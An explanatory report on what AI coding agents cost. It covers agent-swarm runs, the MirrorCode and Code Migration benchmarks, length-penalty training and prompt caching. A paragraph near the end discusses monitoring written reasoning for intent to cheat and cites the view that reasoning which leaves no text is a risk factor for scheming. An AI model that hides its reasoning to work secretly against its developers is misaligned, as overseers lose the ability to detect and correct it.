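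Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes Cursor's next large experiment, which asked agents to rebuild the SQLite database in Rust from its 835-page manual, without source code, tests or internet access. Planner agents divided the work and worker agents carried it out. In some runs, the workers used a cheaper model. Cursor graded the results on a suite of millions of database queries that the agents didn't know about. The costs below come from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

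| Models | Cost | Passed the full suite |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 planning, Composer 2.5 working | $1,339 | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 for both | $1,928 | Yes |
| Fable 5 planning, Composer 2.5 working | $2,234 | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 on its own | $5,153 | Graded only informally |
| GPT-5.5 for both | $10,565 | Yes |
| Fable 5 on its own | $20,057 | Graded only informally |

Four of these runs had the same task and the same test result, but the most expensive cost eight times as much as the cheapest. The four are competing models from about the same period, so the difference shows how much the choice of model affects cost at a given time, not how much costs have fallen.

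Worker costs differed more, at $9,373 for GPT-5.5's workers and $411 for the Composer workers under Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus 4.8 and Composer run used 2.6 billion. Workers accounted for at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so GPT-5.5's workers must have used at least four times as many as Composer's. Composer's lower price therefore explains at most a factor of six in the 23-fold cost difference, although The Decoder attributes the difference almost entirely to price.

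A planner that uses fewer tokens can still make the whole run more expensive. Fable 5's planning cost slightly less than Opus 4.8's, even though its tokens cost about twice as much, so it must have used fewer than half as many. But the workers following Fable 5's plans used several times as many tokens as those following Opus 4.8's, and the whole run cost two-thirds more. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

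The harness mattered at least as much as the models. Cursor ran the same model mixes on its old system and its new one, giving each run four hours. Scores ranged from 11% to 77% on the old system and from 73% to 85% on the new one. Under the old system, Grok 4.5's agents saved 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times the new system's pace, but they mostly collided with one another and Cursor had to pause the run. With Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed every test. The old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908, so measuring tokens per line kept might well have made the old system look more efficient.

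Cursor also wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's agents went into "runaway spirals", and Cursor had no time to rewrite the instructions for it. Token use on a project this size depends partly on how well the harness suits the model, which puts a new model at a disadvantage.

### MirrorCode

The MirrorCode benchmark is designed to measure how large a program a model can build without help. Epoch AI developed it with METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, and released it in June 2026. An agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing the source code. It can run the original on any input and observe the output, and it has the documentation and some example tests. Epoch AI withholds about a third of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers. It counts a program as solved only if the new version's output matches exactly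 on every test.

MirrorCode has larger budgets than most coding benchmarks, which often allow $1 to $10 per task. On the current leaderboard, each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. That token limit is in the same range as the total for the whole C compiler project, if the estimate of the project's cache reads is right. The original study allowed 1 billion tokens for most programs, more for the largest, and set no time limit. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that one agent worked for 19 days on a single large program, at a cost of $2,600. That is the cost of one attempt, not necessarily of a finished program, since no model fully solved some of the programs.

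In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251. Gotree is a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so gotree still counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rules, although the missing test covers a rare case in a niche command. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt it in several programming languages for $100 to $400 each, according to *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026).

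At least one run was perfect on 17 of the 25 programs, and on four more the best run passed over 99% of the tests. The agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest overall solve rate at 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The current leaderboard drops the small programs and changes the budgets, so its scores aren't comparable with these.

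All but a few of the programs are public, and the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI checked for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs the models showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild others the models did show signs of having memorized. Epoch AI concludes that memorization doesn't dominate the results but may contribute to them. A buyer with a private codebase will probably get somewhat worse results for the same money.

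A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) raised a different objection, that many of the programs are collections of separate, standard functions, so an agent can finish them one small piece at a time. That makes gotree's $251 a poor guide to the cost of a program of similar length whose parts depend heavily on each other. The C compiler project partly supports the objection, because its agents did well on hundreds of independent tests but got stuck on the Linux kernel, which was one large problem.

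Short runs can also make a model look weaker on large projects than it is. In early 2026, Li, Ahmed and colleagues had agents translate 21 programs into other languages for *RepoMod-Bench*. The agents passed 91.3% of the tests on projects under 10,000 lines and 15.3% on those over 50,000. They could work for up to four hours, but the best-scoring setup, Claude Code with Opus 4.5, stopped after 38.5 minutes on average. A few months later, Bun's agents translated a program more than twice as long as the largest of these. They had $165,000, a newer model, an engineer watching and a test suite they could run, whereas Li and colleagues hid the tests from their agents. Any of these advantages could account for the difference, so the two results don't show how much the models improved.

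### The same project with successive models

The Decoder reports that on the same MirrorCode tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

Prices explain much of both changes. Anthropic's two-thirds price cut with Opus 4.5 could account for the whole saving for Claude, and GPT-5.5's higher token prices could account for a large part of OpenAI's increase. These comparisons use the same tasks, but the newer models solve more of them, so the spending doesn't buy equal results.

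The largest set of repeated projects comes from Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), which tested 79 models on the same translations of whole programs. Thirty are open-source tools, each translated into four other languages, and ten are business programs translated into Java from COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes. All the results below come from this version of the benchmark, which Vals AI has since replaced.

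| Model | Score | Tokens per translation | Cost per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 64 million | $36.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.3% | 47 million | $30.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.5% | 108 million | $60.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 264 million | $112.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 8 million | $6.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.9% | 35 million | $24.54 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 57.2% | 46 million | $15.68 |
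| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.1% | 19 million | $6.51 |

The token counts must include cache reads, because Opus 5.5's cost averaged 43 cents per million tokens, about a tenth of its price for new input.

From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5, token use quadrupled and the cost of a translation tripled, while the score rose by 23 points. Claude Sonnet showed the same pattern, with token use rising from 129 million per translation for Sonnet 4.6 to 352 million for Sonnet 5.5. At OpenAI, the cost rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then fell with GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol used 45% fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about a quarter as much and scored 12 points higher. It cost almost the same as GPT-5.5 and scored 20 points higher. Token use and cost on whole programs therefore do not consistently rise or fall with newer models.

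The drop in cost is clearer between models with similar scores, though token use does not necessarily fall. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model, scored 44.6%, slightly above Opus 4.7, and cost 83% less despite using about 60% more tokens.

These figures are costs per attempt, and nearly every translation failed some of its tests. Vals AI found that only Fable 5 reproduced any program completely, in six of the 120 translations of open-source tools. Its translations cost $112.10 on average, or about $2,200 for each program that passed every test, counting failed attempts. Several models with higher average scores, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, completed none. Fable 5 would therefore have been the cheapest of the 79 for a buyer who needs an exact replacement, even though its cost per attempt was nearly the highest.

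## Why newer models need fewer tokens

GPT-6.1 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at translating whole programs while using far fewer tokens. The best-documented explanation for savings like this is that developers now train models to be brief. Newer models may also stop sooner on easy problems, do more work per token and make fewer mistakes that they have to fix. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their training, so most of the direct evidence comes from open-weight models and small academic experiments. We can only infer how far each cause applies to a model like GPT-6.1 Sol.

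### How reasoning got longer

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. As *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, a correct answer then earns the same reward at 50 tokens as at 2,000. Longer attempts tend to earn more on hard problems because they leave room for checking and for trying another approach, and this reward has no penalty for length to offset that advantage.

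The extra length seemed worthwhile at first. OpenAI published a chart with o1, its first reasoning model, showing that the model's score on the AIME mathematics contest rose with the computation used per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's reading of the chart, in which about 100 times as much computation raised the score from around 20% to around 80%. The reading is rough because OpenAI left the numbers off the computation axis.

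Some of the growth may have been a side effect of the training method. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, divides the correction for each answer by the answer's length, so each token of a long wrong answer gets only a weak correction. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained a small model this way and found that its wrong answers were longer than its right ones.

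By 2025, reasoning models were clearly wasting tokens on easy questions. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reported that models used hundreds of reasoning tokens on average for trivial questions, such as the capital of Australia. DeepSeek R1-0528's reasoning about which continent Brazil is on included a double check and a discussion of whether to mention the southern hemisphere.

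### Penalizing length

The simplest remedy is to subtract something for every token.

> reward = correctness − λ × length

Here λ (lambda) is the penalty per 1,000 tokens, which sets how much accuracy extra tokens must add to be worth using. Suppose a model can answer a set of problems at three lengths, with the accuracies below. The figures are made up for illustration.

| Length | Accuracy | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.01 | Reward, λ = 0.03 |
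|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 80% | 0.80 | 0.78 | **0.74** |
| 6,000 tokens | 90% | 0.90 | **0.84** | 0.72 |
| 12,000 tokens | 92% | **0.92** | 0.80 | 0.56 |

With no length penalty, training favors the longest answers. A penalty of 0.01 makes it favor the middle length, which halves the tokens and lowers accuracy by 2 points. A penalty of 0.03 makes it favor the shortest, and accuracy falls by 12 points. Going from 6,000 to 12,000 tokens adds only a third of a point of accuracy per 1,000 tokens, so even a small penalty outweighs that gain.

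Length penalties are almost as old as open reasoning models. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (January 2025) describes using one to turn a model with long reasoning into one with short reasoning. According to *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 method put a target length in the prompt ("Think for n tokens") and penalized the model for missing it.

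Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, showed that a developer can cheaply train an existing model to give shorter answers. They applied a length penalty only to correct answers, comparing each one's length with that of other correct answers to the same question. At a penalty strength of 0.2, a correct answer of typical length received a reward of 0.90, one a standard deviation shorter received about 0.95, and one a standard deviation longer received about 0.85. Wrong answers received 0, so a long correct answer always scored higher than a short wrong one.

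Training took about 20 hours on eight processors for a model with 7 billion parameters. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the model's average answer on MATH, a standard set of problems, fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1 percentage point. At 0.2, its answers on AIME 2024 fell from 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2 points. At 0.4, accuracy dropped more sharply, probably because the answers shrank faster than the model could adapt. The penalty caused only part of the reduction in length, since answers to both sets also got somewhat shorter when Arora and Zanette ran the same training without it.

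Later methods cut length without losing accuracy. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model went from 13,213 tokens to 7,923 on AIME 2024 while its score rose from 52.4 to 60.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score to 57.1, so more than half of the improvement would have happened without the new method.

The penalty's effect also depends on which parts of the reasoning it falls on. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the whole answer cut the average length from 9,988 tokens to 5,146 but barely improved accuracy. Penalizing less important steps more heavily cut the average to 4,367 tokens and gave the best accuracy of the variants. A fixed penalty on every step produced the shortest answers but substantially hurt performance on the hardest problems.

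These are small models working on mathematics, but there is also evidence from large ones. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, describes a training method called Toggle in its *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which alternates between two phases. In one, a correct answer earns its reward only if it fits within a token budget, which Moonshot sets from the lengths of the model's own correct answers. In the other, the model can use as many tokens as the system allows. Toggle cut the output of Kimi K2 Thinking by 25% to 30% on average with a negligible effect on its scores. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer.

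The report also compares K2 Thinking with its successor, whose training included a reward for staying within budget.

| Test | K2 Thinking: score and tokens | K2.5: score and tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 94.5, 30,000 | 96.1, 25,000 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 89.4, 35,000 | 95.4, 27,000 |
| LiveCodeBench | 82.6, 25,000 | 85.0, 18,000 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.5, 13,000 | 87.6, 14,000 |

Token use fell by 17% to 28% on the two mathematics contests and the programming test, and rose slightly on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. K2.5 also had a lot of additional training on text and images, so these changes can't all be attributed to Toggle. The controlled test on K2 Thinking is better evidence of Toggle's effect.

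Length penalties also work for agents. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters that learned from more than 100 million attempts at tasks, many of them in software. Each attempt had an effort setting that fixed its token budget. An attempt that ran out of budget received no reward for correctness, and a linear penalty meant that shorter attempts received more reward than longer ones that were equally correct. After this training, Beam matched its earlier performance on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, with fewer tokens.

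It also got better at using long runs. At one high effort setting, its DeepSWE success rate rose from 35% late in training to 41% at the end. A developer can therefore train a model that needs fewer tokens to match an earlier result and still improves when it uses more. This fits the pattern in the closed models' token counts.

Developers limit token use partly for commercial reasons. DeepSeek released two versions of V3.2, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that the official one was trained with stricter token limits to reduce cost and delay. The other, V3.2-Speciale, used more reasoning tokens and performed better.

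The evidence for closed models is more indirect. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less verbose between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, but in 2025 it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning anyone can read. Nous Research found that gpt-oss-120b used an average of 268 reasoning tokens on one AIME problem, while DeepSeek R1-0528 used 3,104. The reasoning from gpt-oss-120b was terse, with little formatting and fewer repeated checks of the answer. Nous Research thinks OpenAI's closed models probably save tokens in similar ways.

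### Stopping early on easy problems

Applying the same penalty to every problem causes trouble because some problems need more reasoning than others. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time with 2,000 tokens and 30% of the time with 12,000. At λ = 0.01, the long attempt has the higher average reward, 0.18 against 0.03. At λ = 0.03, the short attempt scores higher, −0.01 against −0.06, so training would teach the model to give a quick answer that is nearly always wrong. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) identifies this mismatch between penalty and difficulty as one reason simple length penalties often make models worse.

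The usual solution is to make the penalty depend on the problem. Adaptive Length Penalty, which Nohara and colleagues tested, multiplies the penalty by the model's success rate on the problem. The penalty per token is therefore nine times as high for a problem the model solves 90% of the time as for one it solves 10% of the time. Moonshot's Toggle applies its budget only to problems the model already solves often enough. Arora and Zanette's method, which compares each answer with others to the same question, has a similar effect. It saved 77% of the tokens on grade-school problems and 22% on AIME 2024, relative to the same training without a penalty.

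A model can learn when to stop without estimating a problem's difficulty in advance. Attempts that stop at the first plausible answer receive more reward on easy problems, so stopping there becomes more likely, whereas on hard problems such attempts are often wrong and receive no reward.

There are signs of this behavior in released models. Nous Research gave gpt-oss-120b the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle about a game show, and it produced the standard answer in a few short sentences. When the researchers reversed the numbers of cars and donkeys, it worked through the probabilities at length. This kind of saving depends on recognizing a familiar problem, so it may not carry over to unusual work. (Altering the AIME problems made almost no difference to the models' token counts.)

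Trimming works so well partly because extra reasoning stops helping past a certain point and can make answers worse. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), the accuracy of a model prompted to keep thinking rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell steadily as it thought longer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked how answers changed during reasoning and found that overthinking set in at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

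*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes wasteful reasoning, which doesn't affect accuracy, from harmful reasoning, which turns a right answer into a wrong one. Removing either kind saves money, and removing the harmful kind also improves accuracy. That could be why some penalized models score higher than they did before.

Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths, so that each model came in versions with short, medium and long reasoning. Accuracy usually peaked at medium length. One model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 at about 6,600 tokens per answer and 19.5% at over 12,000. Yet when the researchers sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer was right more often in the versions that reasoned longer. Individual answers varied more in those versions because longer reasoning gave each attempt more chances to go wrong.

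On AIME 2025, the hardest test in the study, two of the three models showed no peak and kept improving up to the longest versions. One of them went from 13.3% to 21.5%. The best length depends on the problem, and hard problems may justify much more reasoning than these small models produced.

Overthinking also reduces some models' accuracy more than others'. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested several models on questions with distracting details. Claude models became less accurate as their reasoning grew longer, while OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini stayed nearly perfect. On another task, OpenAI's models improved with longer reasoning but still scored below Claude Opus 4, even after Opus 4's accuracy had fallen. All of these models are more than a year old, and current ones may behave differently.

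### More work per token

Length penalties don't seem strong enough to explain the largest falls in token use. Toggle cut token use by 25% to 30%, while newer models have matched older ones' scores with 76% to 92% fewer tokens. The newer models are also more capable, so they can reach the old scores at a low effort setting.

One way a model can use fewer tokens is by doing more work in each forward pass, a single run through the network that produces one token. The amount of computation in a pass is roughly fixed, so a model that can't finish a calculation in one pass has to write down intermediate results and continue. A model that can do two steps in one pass has fewer intermediate results to write down.

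Researchers measure this by requiring models to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave models easy math problems and estimated their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and time horizons had been doubling about every nine months. Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times.

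Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a wider range of questions and finds slower growth, with doubling times between 246 and 387 days depending on the subject. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing. Models are therefore getting better at working without written reasoning, but Redwood Research concludes that most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from it.

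None of these studies measured how many tokens the improvement saves in ordinary use. Epoch AI suggests that tasks that used to require long written reasoning may now take far fewer tokens, which is plausible but still an inference. Epoch AI also thinks the trend doesn't come from reinforcement learning and may depend on larger models.

Results from Arora and Zanette's two starting models are consistent with larger models needing fewer tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model scored about 93% on MATH with 4,000 tokens per answer, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 84.5% with 5,200. The larger model may have used fewer tokens because it does more work per pass or because it made fewer mistakes, and this comparison can't separate the two. Each pass through a larger network also takes more computation, so using 23% fewer tokens doesn't necessarily lower the cost.

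### Fewer wrong turns

An agent can waste tokens by reading the wrong file, calling a tool incorrectly or writing a fix that fails. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the agent repeats each one until it works. If 80% of tries succeed, the task takes 62.5 turns on average. At 90%, it takes about 56, or 11% fewer. Mistakes that the agent discovers late waste more tokens, because it has to redo the work that depended on them. The record of each failure also usually stays in the context, so the agent rereads it on later turns.

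In the Bun rewrite, agents spent far more time fixing errors than writing the first draft. A model that made half as many errors might have saved a large share of the bill, although some of those errors were a normal part of translating a big program.

Direct evidence that newer models waste fewer turns is much weaker than the evidence for length penalties. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra needs fewer retries but gave no count of turns or failed actions. It quotes Serena Ge, a co-founder of Datacurve, who reports that Astra set a record on DeepSWE "with fewer steps". Ge gives no count either, and OpenAI selected the quotation.

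Total turn counts don't measure waste, because some turns are useful. Astra's shorter runs on office tasks produced slightly worse work, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took more turns than their predecessors and scored higher. Measuring waste would require counting the failed commands, repeated reads and abandoned edits in logs from successive models on the same tasks.

Training for brevity may reduce wasted turns as well as wordiness. Reflection's length penalty covered whole agent runs, so an attempt that avoided a failed edit received a slightly higher reward than one that made the edit and then repaired it. The results give only total output length, so it's unclear how much of the saving came from fewer turns rather than shorter reasoning in each turn.

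### How far the cuts can go

An agent can't use fewer tokens than it needs to write out the finished code. On a big project like the Bun rewrite, finished code was less than 2% of the output, which leaves a lot of room for savings. On a small job, such as a 50-line script, the code may already be most of the output, so shorter reasoning saves little.

A more serious limit is that, as Epoch AI points out, harder tasks often need more steps by their nature, and more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more of them into each forward pass. Even an agent that reasons briefly has to open files, run tests and respond to the results.

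Too much pressure for brevity can also make a model less capable. Moonshot found that models trained under rigid budgets often couldn't use extra tokens when they later had them, and cut their reasoning short on complex problems. Toggle repeatedly switches the budget off to avoid this.

Some researchers are trying to shorten reasoning further by replacing stretches of text with internal numerical states, each standing for several steps. This can save many tokens, but accuracy depends heavily on which text is compressed. *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that compressing arbitrary stretches cut a small model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 54.7% to 17.3%. Leaving the numbers as text kept it at 51.8%. Exact values and names matter at least as much in code, so arbitrary compression would probably do similar damage there.

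People can also check on a model by reading its written reasoning. Reflection monitored Beam's reasoning during training for signs that it intended to cheat on its tasks. Terse reasoning can still serve this purpose, and the published gpt-oss-120b examples are easy to follow despite their clipped style. Reasoning inside a forward pass leaves no text to read, and Greenblatt regards the ability to reason that way as a key risk factor for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Token counts could therefore fall because a model skips needless checks, which does little harm to oversight, or because it does more of its reasoning without writing it down, and overseers can't tell which from the count alone.

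## The cost of re-reading context in long agent runs

Shorter reasoning reduces the number of tokens an agent writes, but agents read more tokens than they write. Each turn sends the whole context again, so if an agent opens a file on the first turn of a 100-turn run, the buyer pays for that file 99 times.

### How the reading adds up

Suppose the context starts at c tokens and grows by a tokens per turn, counting both what the model writes and what its tools return. The first turn reads c tokens, the second reads c + a, and the last of T turns reads c + (T − 1)a. The total is

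> tokens read = Tc + aT(T − 1)/2

An agent run that starts with 20,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 per turn reads 11.9 million tokens over 100 turns. The starting context accounts for 2 million of these and the material added along the way for 9.9 million. At the $8 per million that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2's input, this would cost $95.20.

Only 218,000 of those tokens are new. The other 11.7 million repeat text from earlier turns and are read from the cache at $0.20 per million. With the new tokens at full price, the input costs about $4.08, or $4.52 with the surcharge for storing the new tokens in the cache. The table leaves out that surcharge and the cost of output.

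| Turns | Tokens read | Cost without a cache | Cost with a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.45 million | $27.60 | $1.61 |
| 100 | 11.9 million | $95.20 | $4.08 |
| 200 | 43.8 million | $350.40 | $12.02 |

Halving the run from 100 turns to 50 cuts the number of tokens read by 71%, because the turns removed have the longest contexts. With a cache, the cost falls by 61%. Part of the saving comes from adding less material, but an agent that fitted the same material into 50 turns of 4,000 tokens each would still read only half as much as in the 100-turn run. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer turns, so it reads and writes fewer tokens.

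The example resembles real runs. *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It's Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026), by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gives the token counts for a typical task on the FrontierCode benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 read about 3 million cached tokens and 70,000 uncached ones, and wrote 21,000. It read about 43 cached tokens for every uncached one, compared with 54 in the example.

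### How caching works and when it misses

Before a model writes anything, it converts the prompt into an internal numerical state, a step called prefill. Martin (2026) explains in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that a cache saves this state so the next request can load it instead of computing it again.

The new prompt has to match the old one exactly from the beginning. If anything changes partway through, the provider has to reprocess everything after that point, even text that is identical. Agent software therefore puts the parts that rarely change first and adds new material at the end. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, when someone edits a file that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has already read, the software leaves the old copy in place and adds a note at the end that the file has changed.

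A cache miss can have a trivial cause. Putting the current time in the instructions or listing the agent's tools in a different order each time causes a miss on every request. Switching to another model always causes one because each model has its own cache. On most Claude models, changing the effort setting partway through a session also causes a miss.

Caches also expire, by default after five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. Each use restarts the clock at no charge. The clock starts when a request begins, so if the model takes four minutes to respond, the next request has to begin within about a minute. If an agent waits ten minutes for tests to finish, its cache will have expired.

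A cache miss late in a run is expensive. On the last turn of the example, the provider would have to store 216,000 tokens again at $10 per million instead of reading them at $0.20. That would add $2.12, nearly half the cost of all the reading in the run, while a miss on turn 10 would add about 35 cents. Paying for one-hour storage throughout the run would add $1.31, so it would be worthwhile if it prevented one miss on the last turn.

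Using the cache properly can matter more than choosing a cheaper model. On tau2-bench retail, a customer-service benchmark, Martin found that about 93% of the prompt could come from the cache. Caching that portion cut the cost of running Claude Opus 5.5 by about 73%, with no change in the pass rate.

### Keeping the context short

An agent can also reduce its reading by carrying less text forward. Compaction replaces the history of a run with a summary. Subagents are separate agents that each do part of the work in a fresh context and return only their results. The table shows what the 100-turn example would cost at Fable 5.2's prices with either a 5,000-token summary after turn 50 or four subagents working for 25 turns each.

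| How the agent does the work | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous context | 11.9 million | $4.08 |
| Compaction after turn 50 | 7.3 million | $3.39 |
| Four subagents | 4.4 million | $3.00 |

The costs include writing the summary but no other output, and they leave out the main agent's work in coordinating the subagents. Compaction cuts the reading by 39% and the cost by 17%, while subagents cut the reading by 63% and the cost by 26%. The cost falls less than the reading because nearly all the tokens saved are cheap cache reads. At the prices of Claude Fable 5, whose cache reads cost five times as much, compaction would save 31% and subagents 51%. Cheaper cache reads therefore reduce the savings from keeping contexts short.

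Compaction needs its own request, in which the model reads the full history and summarizes it. Reading 120,000 tokens costs about 4 cents while they are cached, but about a dollar after a long break, because the provider has to process them again. The next turn would incur that charge even without compaction, so a break is no reason to avoid compacting. The greater risk is that the summary omits something the agent needs later. Anthropic recommends compacting between tasks, when the agent is less likely to need the old material.

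Subagents save money only if the work splits into parts that share little context. Each subagent has to process its own starting context, and if several need the same large files, each has to read them separately. A fork can use the main agent's cache, but it also carries a copy of the main agent's entire conversation. When Claude Code starts several agents with the same opening text, it delays all but the first for up to five seconds so that they can use the first agent's cache.

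Selective retrieval keeps material out of the context until the agent needs it. An agent might search a long manual and read one chapter, or load a tool's description only when it is about to use the tool. Martin cut the cost of running OfficeQA Pro, which tests question answering over documents, by about 72% with no significant change in the score. Martin trimmed long documents to their most relevant sections and used Anthropic's cheaper service for work that can wait, but doesn't report how much each change saved.

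### When shorter tool output costs more

Removing text from the context can also increase token use. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes a test of RTK with the Copilot coding agent. RTK is a utility that shortens the output of commands before the agent reads it. Some responses got shorter, but when the missing text mattered, the agent opened the original output or ran the command again, which added turns. On average, tasks used more tokens and took longer, while the completion rate stayed about the same.

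The accumulation formula shows why a few extra turns can do this. In the 100-turn example, cutting 1,000 tokens from a result on turn 50 saves 50,000 tokens of later reading. If the agent then needs an extra turn to recover the missing information, it reads 120,000 tokens on that turn and 2,000 more on each of the 50 turns that follow, for a total of 220,000. The cut therefore saves tokens on average only if it causes an extra turn less than about 23% of the time.

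GitHub then built a more selective version. It does not change source code or the output of arbitrary scripts, reorders search results without dropping any, and shortens only repetitive material such as installation and test logs. An early version also shortened lists of code changes, but GitHub removed that feature after agents in benchmark runs went back for the originals. The final version lowered costs by 5.5% in a trial with users, and in offline tests the agents almost never opened the full output.

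Three other changes saved 2% to 3% each. One removed the line numbers that Copilot had been adding to every file the agent read, a leftover from an older editing method. Another delivered the results of background work directly, so the agent no longer used a turn to ask for them. The third shortened the instructions for launching subagents by about 1,300 tokens per turn. Its first version accidentally made independent agents run one after another, so GitHub stopped the trial to fix it.

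These results may not transfer to other agents. Tighter instructions for file tools saved GitHub money in automated code review but raised costs in its command-line agent. GitHub also tested RTK with only one agent and one set of tasks, so other setups might still benefit from it.

### Long contexts in Claude and GPT

The formula assumes that the price of reading a token doesn't depend on the length of the context. This is true of Anthropic's large models, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI charges more for long requests to its GPT-5.6 models. Once a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens, the price of input and cache reads doubles and the price of output rises by 50%. If the agent in the example kept going, it would exceed that limit on turn 128.

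Epoch AI measured how long each model took to produce its first token, to see whether the models also differ in how they process long prompts. It sent prompts of 50,000 to about 900,000 tokens to two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Sol, and to Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The table shows the delay added by another 10,000 tokens, estimated from curves Epoch AI fitted to the results.

| Model | At 100,000 tokens | At 1 million tokens |
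|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.071 seconds | 0.216 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.136 seconds | 0.324 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.129 seconds | 0.129 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.218 seconds | 0.218 seconds |

In a standard model, each token draws on every token before it, so doubling the prompt roughly quadruples that part of the computation. The GPT results fit this pattern. Claude's response times rise almost in proportion to prompt length, which suggests that Anthropic uses a design that avoids most of the extra work. The evidence is strong for Sonnet 5 and weaker for Opus 5, whose response times varied a lot.

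Response times are only indirect evidence of cost, since they include network delays and depend on how many processors a company uses. Nearly all the text in these prompts was uncached, whereas an agent mostly reads from the cache. The test is therefore better evidence of the cost of a cache miss in a long run than of the cost of an ordinary turn.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, avoids the higher prices by compacting its context before it reaches 272,000 tokens. A Claude agent can continue past that point at the same per-token rate, but each turn still costs more as the context grows. On Opus 5, reading 100,000 cached tokens costs 5 cents and reading 900,000 costs 45 cents. The gap between the two companies' models may be closing, as Epoch AI estimated in a later test that the curvature for GPT-6.1 Sol was 59% lower than for GPT-6 Sol.

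### Claude Fable 5.1

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, it cut the list price of cache reads from Fable 5's $1 per million tokens to $0.25 and left the other prices unchanged. Reported effects on the cost of work ranged from a decrease of more than half to an increase of a fifth.

Anthropic estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost 25% less than Fable 5 for typical workloads and up to about 45% less for highly agentic ones, in an announcement quoted in 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*. At max effort, Artificial Analysis measured the 20% cost increase described earlier, with about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Cognition reported that the cost of a FrontierCode task at medium effort fell 54%, from $5.84 to $2.68, while the score rose slightly.

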